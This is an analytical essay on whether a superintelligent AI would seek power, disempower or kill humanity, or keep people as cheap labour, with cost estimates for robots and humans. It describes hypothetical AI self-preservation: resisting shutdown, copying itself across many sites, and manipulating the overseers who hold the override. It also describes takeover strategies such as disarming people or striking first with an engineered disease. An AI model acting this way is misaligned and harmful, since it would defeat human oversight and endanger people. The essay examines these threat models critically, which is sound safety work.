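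Industry alone could kill people through its waste heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, while the Earth absorbs sunlight at about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. Suppose machines gave off half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, which is about 3,000 times the present rate of energy use. The planet would have to radiate one and a half times as much heat to stay in balance. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would rise by about 11 per cent on that scale, from 15 °C to roughly 46 °C. An industry that doubled every year would reach that level in under twelve years. The energy would have to come from something like fusion or from power beamed down from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. A machine that surrounded the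 Sun with collectors would instead freeze the Earth, unless it let through the tiny share of light that people need.

All these dangers, except the one that comes from people being able to switch the machine off, require the machine to have a very large-scale goal. A machine with the goal of getting one cup of coffee would have no use for half the Earth's sunlight, though it might still disable someone to make sure it got the coffee, as Russell's robot does. The case for expecting extinction therefore depends on how many of a machine's possible goals would lead it to seek power, and how much.

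### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that the 2019 debate had neglected probabilities, and he wanted to prove theorems about them. He and his colleagues modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states, gets a reward in each and always takes the actions that earn it the most reward. They then worked out which actions are best for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to the states.

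Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons. One shuts it down permanently. The other opens a corridor with three rooms, and the machine can settle in any of them. If the four possible outcomes have independent random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so a machine that chooses the best one avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

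Turner and colleagues' argument does not require random values. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and the highest value falls on shutdown in only six. When they say that an action tends to be best for "most" rewards, they mean that, whatever the starting values, it is best under at least as many reorderings as the alternative is. They define power as the average value an agent can achieve across many possible goals. For random values between 0 and 1, the long-run average is 1/2 after shutdown and 3/4 in the corridor, so a machine that enters the corridor is seeking power in this sense.

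The result depends on the machine caring about the long run. The theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A machine that cared only about the next moment would compare shutdown with standing in the corridor, and would choose each half the time. Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. For most rewards it is best to avoid the ghosts, because dying leaves only "game over" and rules out the thousands of other situations the player could still have reached.

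They conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of other agents, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also point out that designers usually try to choose good rewards, and that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally. Clark reports that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Clark also describes a 2023 extension by Krakovna and Kramar, which covers any goal consistent with a system's training but is a formal argument, not an experiment.

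### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that power would help a machine and that it would be rational for the machine to pursue power. The first may be true without the second, because pursuing power has drawbacks and may fail. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would be useful to most people, but hardly anyone tries to become a billionaire.

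In the example with two buttons, fewer random goals justify avoiding shutdown if the machine loses something by doing so. Suppose it loses 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because people fight back. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the share of goals that justify avoiding shutdown drops from 75 per cent to 50 per cent. A loss of 0.5 brings the share down to 27 per cent. Even with a thousand rooms, only about half of random goals justify a loss of 0.5, because a machine that gets more than 0.5 from shutdown would gain less than 0.5 by avoiding it.

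Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that leave her more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. In any one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act.

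The result about one-off decisions has little bearing on power, because people and machines mostly want resources for later use. When a decision affects later choices, as with the two buttons, Gallow's bias towards more choices favours the same button as Turner's theorem. Some defenders of instrumental convergence also say that getting resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. This seems only half right, because one downside of trying is the chance of failure, which greater ability reduces whatever the agent wants. Gallow's conclusion that biases of this kind do not make catastrophe the default outcome is better supported.

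In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that even a machine that seeks power may not seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. He would find more money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that many machines would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

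Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the shutdown button led to a thousand such states, the best outcome would be one of them 1,000 times in 1,003. The reasoning used to predict that machines would resist shutdown would then imply that nearly all of them would accept it.

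A natural reply is that a sophisticated machine would see little difference between one room of sheep and another, so the thousand rooms should count as one. But then the odds depend on which outcomes the machine regards as different, and to know that we need to know something about its goals. If it wants to achieve something in the outside world, Dreamland is as useless to it as shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid both. A machine that people build to do work would plausibly have such a goal, but the theorems don't establish that it would.

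Thorstad's remaining objection is that most reorderings of an agent's values are not values the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With those numbers swapped, he would prefer robbery, but he doesn't think it was merely luck that he didn't turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reorderings that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

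Training might likewise make some goals far more probable than others. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent with real power would do, but he is right about the probabilities, because the three-in-four figure assumes we know nothing about the machine's goals, and we would know at least something about a machine we had trained.

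### Nearly absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He describes power in terms of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent gains power if it keeps every lottery it could already choose and gets some new ones. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer the new position. If the new lotteries extend its range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, it will almost certainly prefer the new position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

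Real choices usually close some possibilities and open others, and it may then be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can have either a shield or a lever. The shield rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The lever raises any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, so the shield is worth 1 to it and the lever 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so the shield is worth 1/3 to it and the lever 1/2. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer.

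Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent can do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about a machine with a good chance of controlling everything than about one with many rivals. Even a machine with that chance might not seize it, if its prospects were already very good or the attempt would mean giving up a great deal. He adds that the lack of a guarantee should not comfort anyone, because a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

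An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would also mean disempowering others, the gap Turner and colleagues had acknowledged.

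### Human override as a cost

Clark tries to show that human control is a disadvantage to a machine without assuming that the machine's goals are random. He considers a machine that needs time to achieve its goal and knows that people could stop it or change the goal. If *v* is the chance that they intervene and *L* is the machine's expected loss if they do, its expected loss from possible intervention is *vL*. Other things being equal, the machine benefits from anything that lowers *v*, whether its goal is to make paperclips or to write poetry.

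Killing people is only one of the responses Clark considers. The machine could also comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people who decide. Its choice would depend on how much it could expect to lose with each response. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that people intervene, and intervention would destroy half of what the machine hopes to achieve. The expected loss from intervention is then 1 per cent. A war with a 5 per cent risk of losing everything would be a poor way to avoid that loss, but persuasion might be worthwhile.

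Clark's more original claim is that if a benevolent machine's goal really requires people to flourish, killing them would defeat it, but the goal may not stop the machine from manipulating the few who hold the override. If a thousand overseers in a population of eight billion lost some of their autonomy, that would affect one person in eight million, so a machine that adds up everyone's welfare would count almost no loss. People would survive and still have an off switch, but nobody would ever use it. Clark accepts that this doesn't follow if the goal forbids violating anyone's autonomy, or if it counts unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone who lives under it.

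He also limits the argument to machines that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction, either as evidence about what they should do or as a way of catching mistakes. A machine that is unsure of its goal may prefer to leave the override alone. The argument also excludes machines with incomplete preferences, and one proposal would give AI systems such preferences so that they accept shutdown. Clark says that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and he concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what a machine will do. A superintelligence might be more likely than present systems to see no value in having people check for mistakes, since they would catch fewer of its errors as it improved.

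### Disarming people and killing them

A machine that regarded people as a threat could disarm them without killing them. To avoid being switched off, it would have to control its power supplies, its data centres and the means of changing its software. To prevent a rival, it would have to control the production of advanced chips, which depends on a few factories, and watch for data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts, which a village couldn't hide. The claim that killing everyone is easier than withstanding a rival leaves out the option of stopping people from building one.

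A machine that spares people can still kill them later, but it may not be able to bring them back if it kills them and then turns out to need them. The bias towards keeping choices open that Gallow describes therefore counts somewhat against extermination. Thorstad cites Gallow for the similar point that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving the machine fewer agents to interact with.

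People would threaten the machine most while they could still destroy it, but that is also when attacking them would be most dangerous, because a failed attack might be its last. Once they couldn't destroy it, it would no longer have to kill them to protect itself. In between, there could be a period when the machine expects to win a war but fears that people will soon catch up. It might then strike first, perhaps with a weapon such as an engineered disease that kills far more people than its safety requires. This seems to be the strongest argument that a machine would wipe out humanity solely because people threatened it, but it requires the machine to be confident of winning and still afraid of people.

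Guarding people would use resources every year, whereas killing them would use resources only once. A machine with plans for the next million years might see that as a reason to kill them. But it would also gain resources every year, so the share it used for guarding people is what matters, and that share would shrink as its industry grew.

Disarmed people would still not be safe, because they could not resist if the machine later wanted their farmland or if its factories began to overheat the planet. The most plausible path to extinction may therefore have two stages, in which the machine disarms people to protect itself and later, out of indifference, lets them die. Whether it would let them die depends on how much it would have to give up to spare them.

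### A machine with no single switch

Omohundro's chess robot copies itself onto other computers to protect itself from being turned off. Spreading across the internet is therefore partly a substitute for attacking people, who would be less of a threat to a machine that had already spread. If it ran at 20 sites and people had an independent 50% chance of shutting down each one, the chance that they would shut down all 20 would be about one in a million. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself need not value any particular body much, so losing one site might hardly matter to it as long as something with the same goals survives.

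But the sites would not be fully independent. They might share an electricity grid or run software that one company can update everywhere at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that governments act together to cut the power to every site, the machine's risk of being shut down is at least 5 per cent, however many sites it has. A few surviving copies on small computers would be of limited use to a machine that needs large data centres to think well. Changing the goals of every copy could be worse for the machine than switching it off, because it would keep working, but towards something its present goals give it no reason to want. Spreading out also gives more people some control over the machine, since anyone who owns one of its computers can unplug that computer.

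Spreading out does little to protect the machine from rivals. Another superintelligence could reach the same computers through the same network, and the machine's own copies could become rivals if their goals drifted apart, even without human help. Spreading out also doesn't reduce the total land and energy the machine uses, so its industry would still put people at risk.

While people run the power stations and data centres, they can threaten even a very widely distributed machine. No single switch could shut it down, but a large enough strike by grid workers could. Killing those workers would also cut off the machine's power. Clark similarly says that people's capacity to intervene in a machine that depends on them comes largely from what they supply. The machine would therefore have a reason to keep the workers content, watch them or replace them, but not to kill them before it could manage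 without them. Once it could, people would have lost much of their power to stop it, along with one of the main reasons for keeping them alive.

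## The view that people would be kept because they cost less than robots

The workers who run power stations would be safe as long as the machine had nothing better to replace them with. According to the cost-of-maintenance argument, people in general would also be safe as long as they cost less than robots.

The idea dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler argued that machines would need human help to reproduce. *Wanted*, a LessWrong thread that collected claims that AI will always need people, cites him. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines a moderately capable AI that makes people its servants while letting them think it serves them. The AI has them build power stations and chip factories and mine rare earths, a job too messy for robots. Stock says people already do all this and are "pretty cheap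 too".

The argument has three premises:

1. The machine needs physical work done, such as mining, wiring and repairs.
2. People do this work at a lower cost than robots.
3. The machine gets the work done in whichever way costs it least.

If all three are true, the machine will have people do the work, so it has to keep those people alive. Any machine that runs on hardware needs some physical work, so the remaining questions are how much people and robots cost, and how much being cheaper protects a person.

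### Armies that work and armies that fight

People who make this argument often speak of robot armies, which could mean a workforce or a fighting force. In the second case, keeping people would let the machine avoid a war. The entertainment site Uproxx argues that engineers teach robots to save resources and avoid risk because robots are expensive, so a dispassionate AI would not try to kill people, which would be difficult and likely to fail. Marginally Clever Robots' *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Kill Everyone* similarly argues that machines that budget their energy would not waste it on fighting people when they could move to space, where nothing rusts.

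These arguments compare the cost of a war with the cost of upkeep. They would apply even to a machine that had no use for human labour, because they don't depend on whether people work more cheaply than robots. But they assume that destroying people would take an army, and Stock describes a way to do it without one. In his scenario, the machine spends a century making itself indispensable to transport, power, water and friendship, then switches itself off everywhere at once. He expects 95 per cent of people to die within months. Hardly anyone attacks the idle equipment, because nobody knows what has happened. The machine later restarts and hunts down the survivors.

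Stock does not believe that this will happen, and his 95 per cent is a guess. The plan also works only for a machine that already has robots to run everything afterwards. Even so, it would cost far less than a war. Eden (2016) found in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising of the films and see the danger in indifference. An indifferent machine would not need soldiers either. If it took over the farmland, it would have to fight starving people only briefly, if at all.

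If the army's job is to police people, its cost is a reason not to keep them, because the machine would need guards only if it kept people. Countries typically have about 300 police officers for every 100,000 people, which comes to 24 million for the whole world. JPMorgan's analysts put the price of a robot ready for supply-chain work at about $120,000, according to The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*. At that price, 24 million robot guards would cost nearly $3 trillion. Cameras, phones and human police would be cheaper, and people already pay for those themselves.

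### What an hour of robot work costs

The argument is much stronger if the army is a workforce, and here there are figures to test it with. A robot's cost per useful hour is

(*P*/*H* + *m* + *e*) / *r*

where *P* is its price, *H* is the number of hours it works before it wears out, *m* is maintenance per hour and *e* is electricity per hour. The last term, *r*, is how much the robot gets done in an hour compared with a person. A robot that works at half a person's speed has an *r* of 0.5, which doubles its cost.

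Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost run from $2 to more than $35. Chaddha and Minevich explain in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (2026) that the estimates include different costs and assume different working hours. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years costs $9 an hour in hardware if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $18 if it works 1,000. The $2 figure is a projection for mass-produced robots by the consultancy Roland Berger in *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026). It covers energy, software and maintenance, but not the price of the robot.

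The most detailed public cost figures are for Digit, a humanoid robot that moves plastic crates in warehouses. Its American maker, Agility Robotics, had to disclose its finances because it planned to list on the stock market. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives a price of about $200,000, a deployment fee of $20,000 and yearly charges of $36,000 for software and maintenance. The total over a five-year life is about $400,000, or $40 an hour if the robot works one ordinary shift each working day.

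Agility's own plan assumes that a Digit works 120 hours a week for five years, about 31,000 hours in total, which would bring its cost down to $13 an hour. The Chinese business site Huxiu points out in *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) that these hours come from a model, not from any robot's record. All the Digits at customer sites have worked about 65,000 hours combined. According to Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, a leased Digit costs $51 an hour on one 40-hour weekly shift and $17 an hour on two ten-hour shifts six days a week. It must work about 68 hours a week to cost less than an American worker, who costs $30.50 an hour with benefits.

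Electricity adds little to the cost of a robot at these prices. Roland Berger gives running times of two to eight hours per charge, so a robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery would draw between 250 and 1,000 watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost no more than ten cents an hour.

The cost comparison depends heavily on productivity, and Agility has not published how many crates Digit moves in an hour. According to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech admits that its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027. JPMorgan similarly thinks that two humanoids do the work of one person. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a BMW manager said the humanoids on trial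 at its South Carolina plant were "still slower than humans".

Some robots have caught up with human workers on single tasks. Huxiu describes parcel-sorting robots at a postal centre in Shenzhen that had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the laboratory but managed only about 100 when they arrived, because the light was poor and the parcels were awkwardly shaped. After half a year of adjustments they reached 1,200, as fast as the best human sorters. Engineers worked nights beside them, which added to the cost, but no published account includes their wages. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker took 18. But the head of a company that makes robots for garment factories told Xinhua that the robots still could not run a whole production flow without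 people.

### What an hour of human work costs

A person's cost per hour is *S*/*w*, where *S* is the yearly cost of supporting the person and *w* is the number of hours worked in a year. Most comparisons use wages for *S*, so the result depends on where the person lives. *Kalkylen*, from the Swedish financial site Dagens PS, uses a price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $45,000 to $75,000, for an industrial robot. In China, where a factory worker costs 80,000 yuan a year, the robot pays for itself in about four to six years, compared with eight months to a little over a year in Sweden. These figures exclude installation, maintenance and supervision, and are based on the assumption that a robot works as well as a person.

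A machine that had taken control would have to provide only what keeps a person alive and able to work. Wages are a poor guide to that cost because they reflect what other employers would pay and also cover taxes, savings and holidays. A Swede who earns five times as much as a Chinese worker does not need five times as much food. The United Nations puts the cheapest healthy diet at about $4.50 a day, so $10 a day might also cover a shared room, clothes and basic medicine. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, $10 a day comes to $1.83 per hour worked, and $3 a day comes to 55 cents.

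The table compares these people with Digit, which appears twice and works at half a person's speed, and with two future robots. For the first, Roland Berger projects a price of $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and gives a running cost of $2 an hour. The second is a hypothetical $5,000 robot for which the machine writes the software. Its maintenance costs 15 per cent of its price each year, in the middle of the range that *CostNav* (2025) gives for service robots. Both future robots work as fast as a person and last 30,000 hours.

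| Worker | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Digit, 40 hours a week | $80 |
| American warehouse worker, with benefits | $30.50 |
| Digit, 120 hours a week | $26 |
| Chinese factory worker | about $6 |
| $25,000 robot | $2.83 |
| Person supported on $10 a day | $1.83 |
| Person supported on $3 a day | $0.55 |
| $5,000 robot | $0.39 |

At 2026 prices, people are clearly cheaper than robots. Digit costs less than the American worker only if it works more than about 100 hours a week, two and a half times as long as she does, and it costs more than everyone else. A $25,000 robot would cost less than wages in China or America, but more than a person the computer supported directly. A $5,000 robot would cost less than even someone living in destitution.

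IDTechEx, a market research company, expects the average price of a humanoid robot to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 by 2030. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports that the company also thinks robots in heavy use could cost less than $5 an hour by then. Companies that sell robots or research have reasons to be optimistic, so prices may well fall later than forecast.

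A price of $5,000 is plausible. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) gives $4,900 as the price of an entry-level humanoid in 2025. Such robots are poor workers, and J.P. Morgan Private Bank warns that their dexterity, battery life and autonomy fall well short of what demonstrations suggest. But Roland Berger says that software lags three to five years behind hardware, and that the main bottleneck has moved from mechanical engineering to AI and the data for training it. A superintelligence would be very good at removing that bottleneck. The cost-of-maintenance argument therefore assumes a machine clever enough to take control of the world but unable to make good use of a cheap robot. This could be true for a while, because robot hands wear out in less than a year of heavy use and making better ones requires factories, but there is no clear reason it would stay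 true.

People are also helping to train the robots. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) compared two ways of showing a humanoid how to do household tasks. Recording a person doing the task took about 33 seconds of labour per demonstration, compared with 141 seconds for operating the robot by remote control. The robot needed more of the human recordings to learn nearly as well, but making them still took less labour overall.

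Software is starting to compete for this work too. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), an AI agent used a simulation to produce robot training data at $107 for the first hour of each task and $81 for each further hour. Equivalent human labour would cost about $290 an hour in North America, though a Chinese supplier quoted $117 with everything included.

### People who already exist

The table includes the cost of building robots, but eight billion people already exist, and others have paid for their upbringing. The machine would therefore replace a working adult only when building and running a robot cost less than supporting that adult from then on, just as a sensible owner keeps an old lorry until running it costs more than buying and running a new one.

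Replacing everyone at once would be enormously expensive. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. A robot that works 120 hours a week at half speed does as much as one and a half people on a 40-hour week, so the machine would need 2.4 billion robots. At $120,000 each, they would cost $288 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* reports that UBTech has opened a plant that can finish a humanoid every ten minutes. The plant makes 10,000 a year, so it would need 240,000 years to build them all. These figures would be lower because many people work at desks, but people would still have a large advantage at first.

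People also feed and house themselves, their minor injuries heal without repairs, and they raise their own replacements without a factory. A machine that hired people, or deceived them in the way Stock imagines, would not have to run farms to feed them. AI agents already buy human labour on a small scale. In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting them hire people for errands that require a body. The agent's owner pays for the errand but not for the rest of the person's upkeep.

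However, this advantage applies only to working adults. A child needs about 18 years of support before starting work, and most people live for some years after they stop. If someone lives for 73 years and works for 45 of them, counting support over the whole life multiplies the hourly cost by about 1.6. For a person supported on $10 a day, the hourly cost rises from $1.83 to $2.96.

A robot that cost $2.83 an hour would therefore be too expensive to replace a working adult but slightly cheaper than raising a child to do the same job. The figures are much too rough to support a difference of 13 cents, but this would be true for some range of robot prices. Within that range, the machine would have a reason to keep its present workers but not to raise another generation. If it acted on cost alone and prevented births, humanity could die out without the machine killing anyone.

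### What else the machine could do with the same resources

The figures so far include what the machine would spend on people but leave out opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same resources. A man who lives in a house he owns pays no rent, but he gives up the rent he could get from a tenant. Similarly, the machine may spend nothing on people who feed themselves, but they occupy land and use energy that it could use for something else.

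People use more energy per hour of work than robots do, unless we count only the food they eat. An adult needs about 2,400 kilocalories a day, which over a year comes to 0.5 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked. A robot that draws 250 to 1,000 watts and works at half a person's speed uses 0.5 to 2 kilowatt-hours for the same work. But people also use fuel and electricity to farm, heat their homes and travel. World energy use averages about 2,500 watts per person, day and night, or 11 kilowatt-hours per hour worked.

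The difference is clearer when measured in land. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person, besides pasture. Solar panels on that plot, at an average of 10 watts per square metre, would produce 20 kilowatts, enough to run 20 robots around the clock. Even at half human speed, those robots would do the work of about 44 people on a 2,000-hour year, while the same plot used for crops feeds one person. The robots would cost $2.4 million at present prices, so nobody would replace a wheat field with solar panels to power them. But as robots got cheaper, the field would become more valuable as a power station, and the machine would give up more by using it to feed a person, even if the person ate no more than before.

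A machine would not need wheat fields for its solar panels while it had empty deserts to put them in. The opportunity cost of leaving farmland to people therefore threatens them only if the machine wants more than it can easily get elsewhere, or if their fields are the most convenient place to build.

*But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar point about cattle. One reason people don't take cows apart for spare parts is that they don't yet know how to turn the parts into anything more useful than a cow. People did find something better than horses. Engines replaced most horses, and those that remain are still useful to someone or have owners who love them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares add that there would be even fewer horses if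 people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate.

### How many people, and how they would live

A need for labour protects only as many people as there are jobs. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* accepts some of the usual reasons for preserving humanity, but only as reasons to keep far fewer people than are alive now. The cost-of-maintenance argument gives the machine no reason to support anyone who can't work. More than 800 million people are over 65, and many younger people are too ill or disabled for physical labour. Human employers live in societies that support such people for reasons other than profit.

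Under the formula *S*/*w*, the machine could also make workers cheaper by spending less on them or making them work longer. Someone supported on $3 a day who worked 3,500 hours a year would cost 31 cents an hour, less than the $5,000 robot. The worse the machine was prepared to treat people, the cheaper robots would have to be to replace them, so people would stay competitive longest if they lived in misery.

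Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They imagine an AI that cares only about symmetry. It might not spare people, even though they have symmetrical bodies and make many wheels, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster. Even if only human beings fit its idea of symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive or breed more symmetrical people, and store them using fewer resources than it would take to let them move about freely.

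Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of hens. People have no more efficient way to get eggs, so hens have the kind of protection that the cost-of-maintenance argument offers. Farmers keep billions of them, often in dreadful conditions, because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Breeders have also changed the birds. Modern hens lay far faster than their ancestors, and some chickens raised for meat grow breasts so heavy that they can't walk. Where conditions have improved, it is because some people care about chickens as well as cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for an AI to keep people alive and well, "it has to care about us at least a little".

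Unlike a hen, a worker who hates his employer can deliberately do bad work. An electrician, for example, can leave a connection loose. The machine would therefore have some reason to treat people well if they did skilled work that was hard to check. This is weaker protection against a superintelligence than against a human employer, because a superintelligence could watch every worker all the time. It also doesn't protect people whose work is easy to check, such as those who carry things from one place to another.

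"Almost never" is too strong as a claim about any moment in history. In 2026 people are the cheapest way to do a great many jobs, and that would still be true if a machine took over tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a machine that can make whatever is physically possible. They also assume that it would keep looking for the best solution, whereas a machine satisfied with a good enough one might not bother to replace workers who already did the job. Their point about conditions does not depend on either assumption, since farmers treated hens badly long before anyone could have replaced the hens.

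### Data, novelty and truth

Some writers expect people to be valuable for what a machine could learn from them, which would not change if robots became cheaper. *AI Needs Us?*, a post on LessWrong, starts from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A short program can produce a thousand heads in a row, but a program that produces the results of a thousand random coin tosses usually can't be much shorter than the list of results. The post argues that human lives are like the random tosses, so no model of them could be complete, and a machine trying to learn as much as possible would have to keep the people themselves.

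The post supports this with the example of billiards. By the ninth collision, predicting the balls requires knowing the gravitational pull of a person standing by the table, and by the 56th it requires knowing about every particle in the universe. People are harder to predict than billiard balls, so this is a good argument that no machine could foresee everything they would do. But it does not show that the machine would care what they do, since billiard balls are also unpredictable and nobody expects a superintelligence to preserve billiard tables for that reason.

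Complexity in this sense is also the wrong reason to value people, because random noise has the most of it. A machine that wanted incompressible data could record radio noise from the sky. One commenter under the post similarly objects that a machine could compute digits of pi forever, using atoms that now belong to people. The author replies that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects. Another commenter answers that the most interesting things would be those the machine designed to be interesting. The argument seems to depend on the machine being curious about people in particular, and a general goal of learning would not make it so.

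*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) offers a more practical reason for the machine to keep people. A system that pursues its own measures of success may drift away from reality. People have their own aims and would keep doing things the machine failed to predict, and it could use those failures to find the limits of its competence. The essay acknowledges that this works only if the machine cannot simulate people well enough in practice.

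In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related claim about variety of opinion. They say a superintelligence could design AI minds that differed from one another far more than people do and used much less energy. The energy claim may not be true of present chips, but the variety claim seems right, because human brains are all built to much the same plan.

If the machine wanted to study people, it would have a reason to let some of them live freely, since captives would reveal little about ordinary life. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines thousands of real planets on which real people live under a false sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*. But the machine could learn as much from a famine as from a good harvest, so its interest in people would not give it a reason to prevent their suffering. It also wouldn't need eight billion subjects. Once it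 had learned enough, it might keep only records, and a commenter in *Wanted* remarks that storing detailed scans of humanity would take very little of the solar system's resources.

The same difficulty affects a plan from xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the company hopes to make an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and expects it to value people because they discover truths and are interesting. They suggest choosing a specific measure of truth and asking what would produce the most of it. If any true statement counts, a machine can produce billions of correct sums without help. If the measure includes only the kinds of truths that people tend to express, keeping people and talking to them is still unlikely to be the most efficient way to get those truths.

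### People as a backup

A last reason to keep people is that they could restore the machines after a failure. According to a contributor to *Wanted*, Vinge said in an interview that people would build up to advanced machines again if all the machines vanished, which makes humanity a kind of backup system. *Marginally Clever Robots* describes a scenario in which a solar flare shuts down every machine in the asteroid belt and only people can turn them back on. The essayist A. Nobody thinks that an advanced AI would probably wipe out humanity, and that the one realistic exception is that people survive as the machine's caretakers.

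People could remain worth keeping as insurance long after robots had become cheaper, because people would survive disasters that destroy electronics. But the machine would not need many of them. Supporting a million people on $10 a day each would cost less than $4 billion a year, compared with $29 trillion for all eight billion. The machine might also do better with spare computers in a deep vault, which need no food or retraining. Human caretakers would have to keep their skills and tools ready for a disaster that might not come for thousands of years, and then want to switch the machine back on.

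## How long such a machine would depend on people

The comparison of costs matters only if the machine can choose between people and robots. For much of the work that keeps computers running, no robot can replace people, so a machine that took over in 2026 would need them whatever they cost. It would depend on them until machines became self-sufficient, meaning that they could maintain and reproduce themselves and their industry without human labour.

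### What keeps the machine running

A large AI data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and its demand can change fast enough to strain the grid. People run the power stations, bring fuel to many of them and replace broken parts. If everyone died, most data centres would fall back on batteries and diesel generators, typically with a day or two of fuel. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels could produce electricity for longer, but supply on a grid has to match demand every second, and nobody would repair power lines after a storm.

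Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling, often with water. Pumping and treating water takes electricity, and many power stations need water. *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026), a review of 12,825 studies, reports that power and water systems both use computers for monitoring and forecasting. A long failure of electricity, water or computing could therefore stop the other two.

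A machine spread across the internet also needs cables. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars. Lee mentions the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Such jobs are so scattered that no single region could supply all the workers. For example, if the machine needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

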